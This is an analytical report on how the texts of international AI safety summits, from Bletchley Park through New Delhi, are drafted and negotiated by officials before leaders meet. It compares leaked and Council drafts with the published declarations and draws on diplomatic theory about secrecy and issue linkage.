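# Negotiating the results of AI safety summits before leaders meet

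## What is settled before leaders meet, and who settles it?

AI safety summits are international meetings where governments, usually with the companies that build the most capable AI models, discuss the dangers of those models and announce how they plan to address them. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The summits usually produce a declaration, which is a joint, legally non-binding political text that governments endorse.

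Officials write nearly all of an AI safety summit's text before any president or prime minister discusses it. They do the same for two older summits, the G7 (a yearly meeting of seven large rich democracies and the European Union) and the G20 (which adds the big emerging economies). The AI summits borrowed working methods and some staff from both. The UK government chose two people to prepare the Bletchley summit: Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, who had already negotiated for Britain at the G7 and the G20. Whether this process can produce real agreements on AI safety, or mostly produces wording that nobody objects to, depends first on what officials settle in advance.

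### How a summit text comes together

In diplomacy, a sherpa is the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit but cannot make the final decision. The name comes from the Himalayan people who guide climbers and carry their loads. The sherpas' assistants are called "sous-sherpas" and "yaks", according to Bloomberg's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018).

John Kirton's *The Significance of the Seven-Power Summit* describes how the G7 prepared for its summits around 1989. In the autumn before a summit, the sherpas told one another what their leaders wanted and what they could not accept at home. In early winter they discussed the summit's structure and likely agenda. About two months before the summit, they discussed what the leaders would talk about and what the communiqué (an older word for a declaration) might contain. At a fourth meeting, within a month of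 the summit, they worked on the exact wording of a "thematic paper", which was effectively a draft communiqué.

At the G20, the host country writes the first draft of the leaders' declaration. NDTV reported that India's sherpa, Amitabh Kant, presented a full draft to the other sherpas at their third meeting. The meeting ran from 13 to 16 July 2023, eight weeks before the leaders met in New Delhi, and India's Press Information Bureau (2023) described the more than 120 delegates as "co-authoring" the declaration. Writing the first draft gives the host some advantage. *Texts*, by Allan and Chasek, describes long quarrels in environmental talks over whose version should serve as the starting point.

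From then on the draft fills up with square brackets, which mark any word, paragraph or whole document that at least one party objects to. When the 2015 climate talks entered their last round, the draft of the Paris Agreement's central article had six bracketed versions of the temperature limit, and "shall" was bracketed next to "agree to". Negotiators could not agree whether countries were taking on commitments, contributions, actions or plans, so for a time they typed four hash signs instead. Brackets show the range of options but not who wants which, and the draft has no legal standing. Sherpas can remove a bracket by choosing one option or dropping the passage. They can also soften the wording with a phrase such as "as appropriate" or "to the extent possible", which, as Allan and Chasek point out, gives a country a way out later.

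Each sherpa also has to clear the wording at home. In Kirton's account, finance officials drafted the passages on exchange rates and finance ministers reviewed them before the sherpas took them up. Some sherpas, jealous of their role, insisted that these passages had no status. The leader gives the final clearance. During the 2018 G20 summit, an official told Fortune (2018) that some delegates would seek a final sign-off from their leaders before the text came out. Even a leader's approval may not hold. Bloomberg recalled that in June 2018 Donald Trump withdrew American support from a G7 communiqué he had just agreed to.

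Leaders are left to settle whatever text is still in brackets. Around 1989, the sherpas worked through the final night and handed the unresolved text to the leaders in the morning. At two recent G20 summits, they seem to have left very little. In *G20 India leaders' declaration nearly failed. A non-negotiable plan saved it*, Kant (2025), the Indian sherpa, recalls that by September 2023 everything was agreed except the passage on the war in Ukraine and other conflicts, which had gone through more than 16 drafts. He and the sherpas of Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia drafted a final version. At midnight before the summit, he presented it to the other sherpas and, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's backing, told them it was not negotiable. Kant gives himself the leading role in this account, but the declaration that the G20 (2023) leaders adopted has the same six paragraphs as the draft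 he prints, apart from a few commas.

Two years later, in Johannesburg, the G20 sherpas negotiated from Sunday until 8:30 on Friday morning, the day before the summit opened. Fabricius (2025), in *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders' Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit*, reported that Argentina had fought any reference to gender, and that Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to support for renewable energy. He could not yet tell how far South Africa had weakened the text to secure agreement.

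Leaders influence the wording mostly through the instructions they give their sherpas beforehand and their power to refuse the text at the end. This leaves the meeting free for other things. Before the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, Kirton already called the communiqué "pre-negotiated" in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), and the leaders were due to spend a separate session with the heads of AI companies.

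The AI summits use a more limited version of this system. They have sherpas. The Oxford Martin School's profile *Henry de Zoete* describes him as Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. But the series has no formal structure, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that it relies heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. Time is also short. A week after Bletchley, Clifford told MPs that he had joined the department in charge only ten weeks earlier.

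### What a summit can produce, and which of it binds

A declaration is the most visible outcome, and the AI summits' declarations are not legally binding. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Bletchley's was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement (*Oral evidence*, 2023). If governments cannot agree on a declaration, the host can publish a chair's statement, usually a summary in its own name. G8 hosts did this every year from 2002 to 2006, according to *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?* (Koch, 2017). Diplomats care a good deal about the difference. Before the Johannesburg summit, the United States said it would oppose anything stronger than a chair's statement, although it did not plan to attend, Daily Maverick reported.

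Two governments may also use a summit to conclude a bilateral understanding, and whether it is legally binding depends on its wording. DFAT's *Guidance Note*, from Australia's foreign ministry, pairs the treaty phrase "have agreed as follows" with the non-binding "have reached the following understanding", and "enter into force" with "come into effect". A table of British practice on the Council of Europe's website pairs "shall" with "will" and "obligations" with "commitments", so in that usage a "commitment" is not legally binding. Titles are a poor guide, because some states also use "memorandum of understanding" for binding texts.

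In 2026, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, provisionally defined a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that, "as such", gives nobody rights or duties under international law and is not binding there in any other way (Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). The definition includes "as such" because these agreements can still matter legally, for example when lawyers interpret a treaty, and can have binding effects under a country's domestic law, as Fife (2026) explained for the drafting committee in *Non-legally binding international agreements*.

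A summit can also set up a new body or channel. At Bletchley, ministers commissioned a report on the state of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair it, and each of the 28 countries would nominate experts. Two further summits were also planned. A body of this kind is binding only if its founding text is, and Bletchley's was not, but it gives governments a place to continue their work after the declaration has dropped out of the news.

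The Commission's definition excludes private entities, so it does not cover company pledges. Nine AI developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models for extreme national-security risks before release. Clifford said of the agreement's legal force: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

Lastly, a government may time a national announcement for the meeting. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Emran Mian, a senior official, put its funding at £100 million for that financial year and the next. The institute was easy to deliver because no other country had to agree to it. Such an announcement has only the legal force that the country's own laws and budget give it, and a later government can undo it.

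### Packages and confidential channels

A package is a set of measures that negotiators agree to as a whole, so that each side accepts some it dislikes in return for others it wants. For instance, a government wary of outside tests on its companies' models might accept them if the same deal gave it the results of tests done elsewhere. A long declaration may contain no such trade. Fabricius reported that different countries objected to different paragraphs in Johannesburg, but did not report any trade between these objections. Readers can rarely find a trade in the finished text. Allan and Chasek caution that neither drafts nor final documents can show which issues negotiators swapped at the last minute.

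In a confidential channel, participants keep the content of their talks, and sometimes the talks' existence, from the public while the talks go on. Most summit preparation keeps only the content secret. The British government named its Bletchley negotiators in a press release. After the summit, Clifford told MPs which broad questions remained open, including whether companies should release their most powerful models for anyone to copy, but he would not discuss the negotiations or what anyone had said in closed sessions. The prime minister also announced that three leading AI companies would give Britain access to their models, while officials and the companies were still negotiating the terms in private.

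Keeping the existence of talks secret limits scrutiny much more than keeping only their content secret. When outsiders know that talks are under way, a parliament can summon the negotiator and a journalist can ask who was in the room. Otherwise, they cannot ask about the talks until a participant discloses them or somebody leaks them.

### A test of substance

To compare summits consistently, this report uses one working definition throughout: a commitment is "substantive" if it states who will do what, by what date, and how this will be checked. The definition was written for this report and does not come from a treaty or scholar.

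The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains a good example of a weak commitment. On the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation, and broaden it with further countries". The signatories are 28 countries and the European Union, and no one in particular is responsible for carrying this out. They promise to cooperate more than before, but the sentence gives no measure of how much they cooperated before, no date and no means of checking. The purpose of the cooperation is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies the only verb that would require more than studying the risks. The declaration uses the same hedge elsewhere, when it has the countries "collaborating as appropriate" on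 their safety policies. The only future date in the declaration is in the sentence where the signatories look forward to meeting again in 2024.

By comparison, the G20's New Delhi declaration commits leaders to discussions at the World Trade Organization with a view to a "dispute settlement system accessible to all members by 2024". This commitment has an actor, a date and a recognisable result. It still falls short, because the leaders promise only to hold discussions and set out no way to check on them.

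At the Seoul summit, governments secured commitments from companies to present risk management frameworks at the Paris summit, according to Velasco and colleagues. These commitments specify a set of companies, a document and a deadline, so outsiders can at least see whether a company has published anything. Company commitments and annexes may be better places to look for precise promises. Kirton noticed long ago that precise commitments about national responsibilities tend to end up in an appendix.

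The test concerns only form, so a trivial promise can pass it and an important statement can fail. Clifford counted it as an achievement that China and the United States had signed a shared account of what frontier AI is and why it is risky, but that account contains nothing that can be checked by a date. Passing the test also doesn't mean that anyone will keep the promise.

### The AI summits

| Summit | Date | Host | Level of attendance | Main text |
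|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Mainly ministers; one smaller leaders' session | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders by video link; ministers in person | Seoul Declaration |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Leaders in person, with ministers and companies | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
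| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 (as scheduled) | India | Leaders in person, with ministers and companies | New Delhi declaration |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | "High-level"; governments, companies, researchers, civil society | None yet |

Strictly speaking, a leaders' summit is a meeting of heads of state or government. The Paris and New Delhi summits fit that definition, but only the video session at Seoul does. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke at a session with Modi and Brazil's President Lula, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

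Bletchley was part leaders' summit and part ministers' meeting. On its second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a session for ten countries, the European Union and the AI companies, while ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met separately. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) refers to the people in Sunak's session as "world leaders", although the United States had sent its vice-president. The companies' testing pledge came out of that session. The scientific report, which outlived the summit, came out of the ministers' meeting, where governments reached agreement without their leaders present.

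*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, announces a series of preparatory events and names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that the aim is to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches".

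## What had been agreed before the four AI summits opened?

Officials had settled nearly all the wording of the Paris and New Delhi declarations before each summit opened, and probably that of the Bletchley Declaration too. Drafts of the Paris and New Delhi declarations became public, so anyone can compare them line by line with the final texts. The main evidence for Bletchley is a news report about one draft. Even less is known about how the Seoul texts were drafted.

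Many of the useful documents come from Brussels. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs permission from member governments before it endorses even a non-binding text for the Union. It asks them for authority to negotiate, shows their officials the drafts and then seeks approval for the final wording. Each step leaves a dated paper that helps show when a host had a finished text, but these papers reveal little about who argued for what.

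### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain had sent a draft communiqué to other governments about two weeks before the summit. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Fortune (2023) carried Bloomberg's report on 19 October. According to a version of the report in The Edge Singapore, the draft was from 16 October, and officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit opened.

Bloomberg quoted one sentence of the draft that also appears, slightly altered, in the published declaration. In the draft, "significant, even catastrophic, harm" could come from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models. In the text that the UK government published, "serious, even catastrophic" harm could come from their "most significant capabilities". The published text kept the word "catastrophic" and the particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology that Britain had wanted. One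 sentence is weak evidence, but it suggests that two weeks of negotiation changed the tone of the British text more than its argument.

It is unclear whether officials met their deadline. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the agreement to 1 November, the first day, and mentions the discussions only after it. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that the United States and China signed on the same day their delegates shared a stage at the opening session. Twenty-eight governments and the EU could hardly have read, disputed and cleared a new text in a few hours, so their delegates must have arrived with approval from home, or close to it.

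Britain found it harder to decide whom to invite. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while his team felt that an agreement without Chinese support would mean far less. The team was also unsure whether China would accept. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised the invitation. Sunak defended it in a speech on 26 October, the day after the target date for the final wording, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Neither account gives the date when Chinese officials first saw the draft, which matters because a country that joins late can often do little except accept or refuse the text.

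The declaration doesn't mention chips or the open release of AI models, subjects on which Washington and Beijing were then quarrelling. Two passages also let each country shape its policies to its own "national circumstances". On 17 October, the day after the date on the draft, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips, and China's foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition. At the opening session, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, defended the open release of AI models. He also said all nations had a right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, interpreted as a reference to the chip limits.

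Observers disagreed about how much China's signature was worth. Drexel told Henshall that the United States and China were not coming together at all. He said American diplomats often complain that China makes cooperation on common problems depend on the wider rivalry. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought narrow cooperation could survive bad relations, and pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed during the Cold War. The declaration cannot show which view is right, because it required neither country to give anything up.

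With the declaration done, the meeting could turn to company testing, the scientific report and the next two summits. The UK government statement on testing, from the second day, does not list China among the governments that took part. But *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, reports that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders that day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time. Either he joined a different session or he attended the one on testing without China endorsing the result.

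The list of signatories stayed open afterwards. New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024, and India then made greater use of the same flexibility.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced two main government texts, a declaration from the leaders and a statement from the ministers who met the next day. The leaders also issued a separate Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. According to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), the declaration includes an agreement to create or expand AI safety institutes and to cooperate on research, and ten countries and the EU committed in the Statement of Intent to an international network of such institutes. Brookings found that the declaration and the ministers' statement had much less to offer about next steps on innovation and inclusivity.

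The most precise promise was about thresholds for severe risk, and it comes from the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, quotes the passage. Governments agreed to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk posed by" frontier models would be severe without proper safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. The wording on next steps was weak, since governments had only the "ambition of developing proposals", but it did include a deadline, the Paris summit.

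It is hard to establish how much of this officials had ready before the summit, but part of it rested on decisions governments had already taken at home. Britain already had its safety institute, and Ritchie and colleagues note that the United States had set up its own alongside it. A promise to link institutes is easier to negotiate when the two leading countries already have them. The first draft of the scientific report, which ministers had commissioned at Bletchley, was also ready for Seoul.

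China attended but did not sign the declaration. Brookings calls the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it regards as centred on the West. Ritchie and colleagues add only that China did not rule out taking part later. A simpler explanation for China's absence from the leaders' text is that it was not in the video session that produced the text, which included the same ten countries and the EU that had joined Sunak's session at Bletchley. This does not explain why China also did not endorse the ministers' statement, because it took part in the ministers' day.

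China's decision not to sign was not part of a general boycott, since a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the safety pledges that developers made at Seoul. Brookings guesses that Beijing approved this as a trial. Neither Brookings nor Ritchie and colleagues cite a Chinese official on the decision not to sign, so their explanations are outsiders' inferences.

### Paris, February 2025

The Paris statement is the first whose progress outsiders can follow week by week, through the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission told member governments in November 2024 that it meant to endorse a text in Paris. On 2 December, ten weeks before the summit, they authorised it to negotiate. It showed drafts to a working party of telecoms officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. It submitted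 what it called the final version on 4 February.

All the member governments had approved that version by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Only Italy added a reservation. It wanted to decide later whether to join a new "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", because there were still too few details about it.

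In the week before the summit, Transformer published a complete leaked draft dated 30 January, which several sources had passed to it. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency released on 11 February, is almost identical to the draft and even repeats its error "though the creation of network of Observatories".

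The published statement gives the number of countries taking part as "over 100", where the draft had two placeholder letters. It also has three footnotes that are missing from the draft as Transformer printed it. One limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Another names the nine founding members of the new platform, and Italy is not one of them. The third links the promised "dialogues" on AI governance to an existing United Nations process, the World Summit on the Information Society.

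One sentence in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, differs from both the leaked draft and the published statement. In the Council's version, the signatories have "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance, while in the other two they only "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. Perhaps two versions were circulating at once, or perhaps the French drafters restored the old sentence after the EU had voted. The change is trivial, but it shows that small edits were still possible in the last few days. The published wording also has less substance, since it reports no work by the signatories.

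The statement does not mention the thresholds that governments had promised to work on before Paris. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but sets no timetable for following them up. The only risks it mentions are those to "information integrity". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Transformer linked this to the host's views, since the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic AI risks as "science fiction".

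The critics whom Transformer quoted mostly cared about safety, but France had planned a broader meeting. The Council's account lists five topics, including trust in AI. Judged against that broader agenda, the statement did a little better. It announced the platform and an observatory on AI's use of energy, and Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, welcomed both. The limited treatment of safety therefore looks more like the host's choice of agenda than a concession France made in the last round of bargaining.

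The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. Vice-President JD Vance gave the clearest American explanation in a speech at the summit, warning that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. Stronger passages on security might have won Britain over, but they would not have addressed Vance's objection and might have strengthened it.

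The organisers could have foreseen the American refusal. Transformer had pointed out that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made an American signature doubtful. Bradley had said that signing a similar text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if it declined, Britain should consider doing the same. The wording did not change in response. By then a substantial rewrite would have been difficult, because the EU's approval was under way or complete and the new text would have had to go back to 27 governments with only days left.

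The French list of signatories names 57 countries. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) counted 58, which matches the number of numbered entries for states, but Estonia appears twice. The list also includes international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Preparation for New Delhi ran later, at least on the European side. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2026) shows that EU ambassadors approved the authority to negotiate on 28 January, without discussion and 19 days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) gave national officials the full text by 10 February. This text was "revised", according to its covering note, so at least one earlier version existed.

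Three days later, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) presented the text for approval, with the same wording. A further Council of the European Union entry puts the decision on the ambassadors' agenda for 18 February, when the summit was already in its third day. The final declaration, as the AI Impact Summit (2026) issued it, differs from the two drafts only in these places:

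| Passage | Drafts of 10 and 13 February | Published declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Date written "18-19 February 2026" | Date written "February 18 - 19, 2026" |
| Opening sentence, on who took part | "(number) countries*" | "countries" |
| Preamble, on the seven pillars | "centered" | "centred" |
| Preamble, on other initiatives | "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| Preamble, on shared understanding | "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
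| Science, on the network of institutions | No comma before "in order to" | Comma added |
| List of endorsers | "Endorsing countries", followed by A, B and C | "Endorsing countries/international organizations", followed by names |

Between 10 February and publication on 21 February, the negotiators corrected two mistakes in English, changed an American spelling to a British one and moved some punctuation. They also deleted the blank left for the number of countries, which was sensible because the number was still changing. Everything else is identical, including every passage that describes an initiative or a commitment.

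Any real bargaining therefore took place before 10 February, and little of it is visible. The best available source, the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), says that India first proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. Both February drafts use the new name, so the change had been made by then. DGA Group also takes the absence of the word "inclusivity", a theme of Modi's speech, as a sign of outside pressure. This evidence is weaker, because the word is also missing from the February drafts and may never have been in the text, even if it was a theme of the host's speech. The EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's separate initiatives because it thought they duplicated UN work.

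The declaration has seven thematic parts. Most begin with a general statement about the importance of a topic such as research infrastructure, and then the signatories "take note" of a voluntary initiative. Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The phrase appears six times in the declaration, and "voluntary" appears ten times. The part on secure and trusted AI comes closest to safety, with the signatories recognising the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance".

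#### The late publication

The declaration was due on Friday 20 February, the summit's last scheduled day. That day the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of a "huge consensus" but would not give details. He said that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped for over 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Vaishnaw promised the text and the list of names for Saturday. The text had still not appeared by Saturday afternoon, but India published it later that day.

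Vaishnaw's explanation fits the documents. If delegations had still been fighting over the wording, the published text would probably show some trace of it, and there is none. Parts of the text were also public by then. On Friday, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) quoted a line from it, and MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described a draft it had obtained. One important government may have been slow to give its approval, and India may have preferred not to mention this. Still, the wait helped India, because the number of endorsements rose from more than 70 on Friday to 88 on Saturday without India having to change a commitment.

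#### How the United States could sign

Also on Friday, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A day later, the United States was among the declaration's endorsers (ThePrint, *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

The two positions are compatible because the declaration requires so little. It creates no authority over AI and no binding rules for countries. It describes cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", and almost every initiative in it is labelled "voluntary". The Paris statement was not binding either, but in it participants reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, and called for a "global reflection" on subjects that included gender equality and linguistic diversity.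 An administration opposed to global governance therefore had something to refuse in Paris but not in New Delhi.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. The United States also got a text it liked better, a bilateral statement with India, issued the same Friday, that favoured an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The two governments may have treated the bilateral statement and the American endorsement as a package, but this is speculation based only on the timing.

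The European Commission said in its press release that endorsing the same declaration reaffirmed the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", although another government had endorsed it while rejecting global governance. The text can be read both ways because it never addresses the question of global governance.

#### How many signed

News reports gave 86, 88 and "more than 90" signatories because they counted different things on different days. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) correctly lists 88 signatories for 21 February, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). ThePrint's headline mistakenly called all 88 "nations".

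Three more countries then joined, bringing the total on 24 February to 91, or 89 countries and two organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) identifies the three as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. "More than 90", used for example in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), refers to that later total. The list on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it evidently dates from between the additions.

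Countries could sign without much presence in New Delhi. China signed, although Perrigo describes it as all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Russia and Ukraine also signed, as did Iran and Israel.

### The four texts against the test of substance

The table applies the working test of a substantive commitment to the strongest promise that each summit's government texts contain.

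| Summit | Who | What | By when | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | The signatories together | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks, and "risk-based policies" in each country | No date | No method |
| Seoul | The signatories together | Develop proposals for thresholds of severe risk | Before the Paris summit | No method, though outsiders could see whether proposals appeared |
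| Paris | Nine named countries | Support public-interest AI projects through a new platform | No date; the platform had already been launched | No method |
| New Delhi | Nobody in particular | Take note of voluntary initiatives and continue to cooperate | No date | No method |

None of the four statements passes the test, and New Delhi's fails every part of it. Seoul's comes closest, because a reader could have checked the Paris statement nine months later for the thresholds. The Paris statement is the only one that names particular countries, in a footnote about a project that has little to do with frontier risks.

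The Bletchley Declaration fails too, but in it China and the United States both accepted a warning of catastrophic harm. Neither later text that China signed contains as strong a warning. As a crude measure of the change, the word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, including compounds and plurals, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration.

### Did wider signature go with weaker content?

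Adding signatories appears to have weakened the summit texts on safety. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley text, 57 countries the Paris statement and 89 the New Delhi declaration, and the content on safety shrank each time. In Seoul, leaders from only ten countries and the EU agreed on a network of institutes, which Brookings regarded in 2024 as the most concrete result of the series. One explanation is that each additional government can bracket any wording it dislikes, so a host who wants every government to sign has to keep removing text.

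The details fit this explanation less well. The promise on thresholds came from ministers at Seoul, who represented nearly as many countries as had signed the Bletchley Declaration, yet it was more precise than anything in that declaration. Something other than the number of signatories therefore made the difference. China's absence may have helped, and so may six more months of work by officials.

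A weak text does not guarantee signatures. In Paris, France asked governments for very little on safety, but the United States and Britain still did not sign, and Britain objected partly because the statement did too little. In New Delhi, the wording was fixed by 10 February, before the late signatories joined, so they cannot have weakened it in exchange for signing. More likely, they found it easy to join late because the text had so little in it. India may still have softened its earlier drafts because it expected to want many signatories, and the renaming of the Safety Commons would fit that.

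Two other things changed over the same period, and four summits are too few to separate their effects. Each host chose a different agenda. Britain wanted to discuss extreme risks, France added work, culture and the public interest, and India concentrated on access and development. The American government also changed in January 2025, between Seoul and Paris. The two declarations with real content on safety came before that change and the two weak ones came after it, so it would explain the pattern about as well as the number of signatures does.

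The surviving drafts are also all late. The Bletchley draft dates from 16 days before the summit opened, the leaked Paris draft from 11 days before, and the first available New Delhi draft from six days before. If a host gave up a strong proposal to win over a reluctant government, it probably did so before these drafts were written. Earlier drafts would show whether India or France ever proposed a deadline or a way of checking compliance, and who objected.

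The number of signatures may matter less than whether the United States and China sign, and what they sign. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so an agreement on them does not need much of the rest of the world. Of the two countries, only the United States joined the Seoul declaration, and only China joined the Paris statement. Both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk.

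## Why negotiate in confidence, and what does secrecy cost?

Outsiders cannot tell what France or India gave up in the early drafts of their summit declarations, because officials bargained over those drafts in private. Putnam noted in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that most professional diplomats value secrecy, and political scientists have tried to work out when they are right to. Their models deal with trade, pollution and military crises rather than AI, but they help explain why a government might offer in private what it would refuse in public, and what other people lose when it does.

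### Bargaining at two tables

A negotiator needs terms that both the other side and people at home will accept. Putnam describes this as a two-level game. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement with each other, and then each has to win support for it at home, a step he calls ratification. He uses the word broadly, to include not only a US Senate vote on a treaty but also, for example, trade unions' response to an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The unions can block ratification by refusing to cooperate. An AI declaration needs no parliamentary vote, but an agreement to share safety tests would fail if the agencies and companies that run the tests refused to hand them over.

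Putnam's main concept is the "win-set", the set of all agreements that would win enough support at home if the only alternative were no agreement. A deal is possible only if the win-sets of all the parties overlap. Everyone has to approve the same text, so nobody can amend it at home without reopening the talks abroad. Each extra government adds another win-set that the text has to fit.

A large win-set makes agreement easier but weakens a negotiator, because the other side can push for more if it knows he could accept worse terms. Negotiators therefore like to point to constraints at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. If both sides narrow their win-sets this way, they may leave no agreement that both could accept. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United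 States to make fewer agreements and bargain harder, since most of their citizens lose little when talks fail.

Division at home can make a deal easier to reach, as Putnam shows with a small calculation. Suppose a country has to choose between agreement X, agreement Y and no agreement:

- 45% of its people prefer X to no agreement, and no agreement to Y.
- 45% prefer Y to no agreement, and no agreement to X.
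- 10% like Y best, but prefer X to no agreement.

Either agreement would beat no agreement by 55% to 45%, so the negotiator can accept whichever one the other country wants and still get it approved at home. If 90% of people held the first view and 10% the last, only X could pass.

Putnam developed the theory from a real case, the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth. Within each government, a minority already wanted what the other governments were demanding. Schmidt acted reluctant in public, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favoured the stimulus and was letting others push him into it. American negotiators sometimes invited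 foreign officials to put more pressure on Washington over oil imports. Such tactics depend on secrecy. If Schmidt's opponents in the finance ministry and the central bank had known what he wanted, they would have had less reason to believe that Germany was yielding to its allies.

### How linking issues creates a deal

The Bonn agreement was a package, and each part would have been harder to agree on alone. Researchers call this technique issue linkage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe it as a framework in which countries commit to negotiating on two issues jointly instead of one. Linkage was seen as a tool of powerful countries, because in most of the well-known cases a country that dominated one issue was trying to use its power to win on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually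 advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain how linkage can also let countries complete more agreements that benefit all of them.

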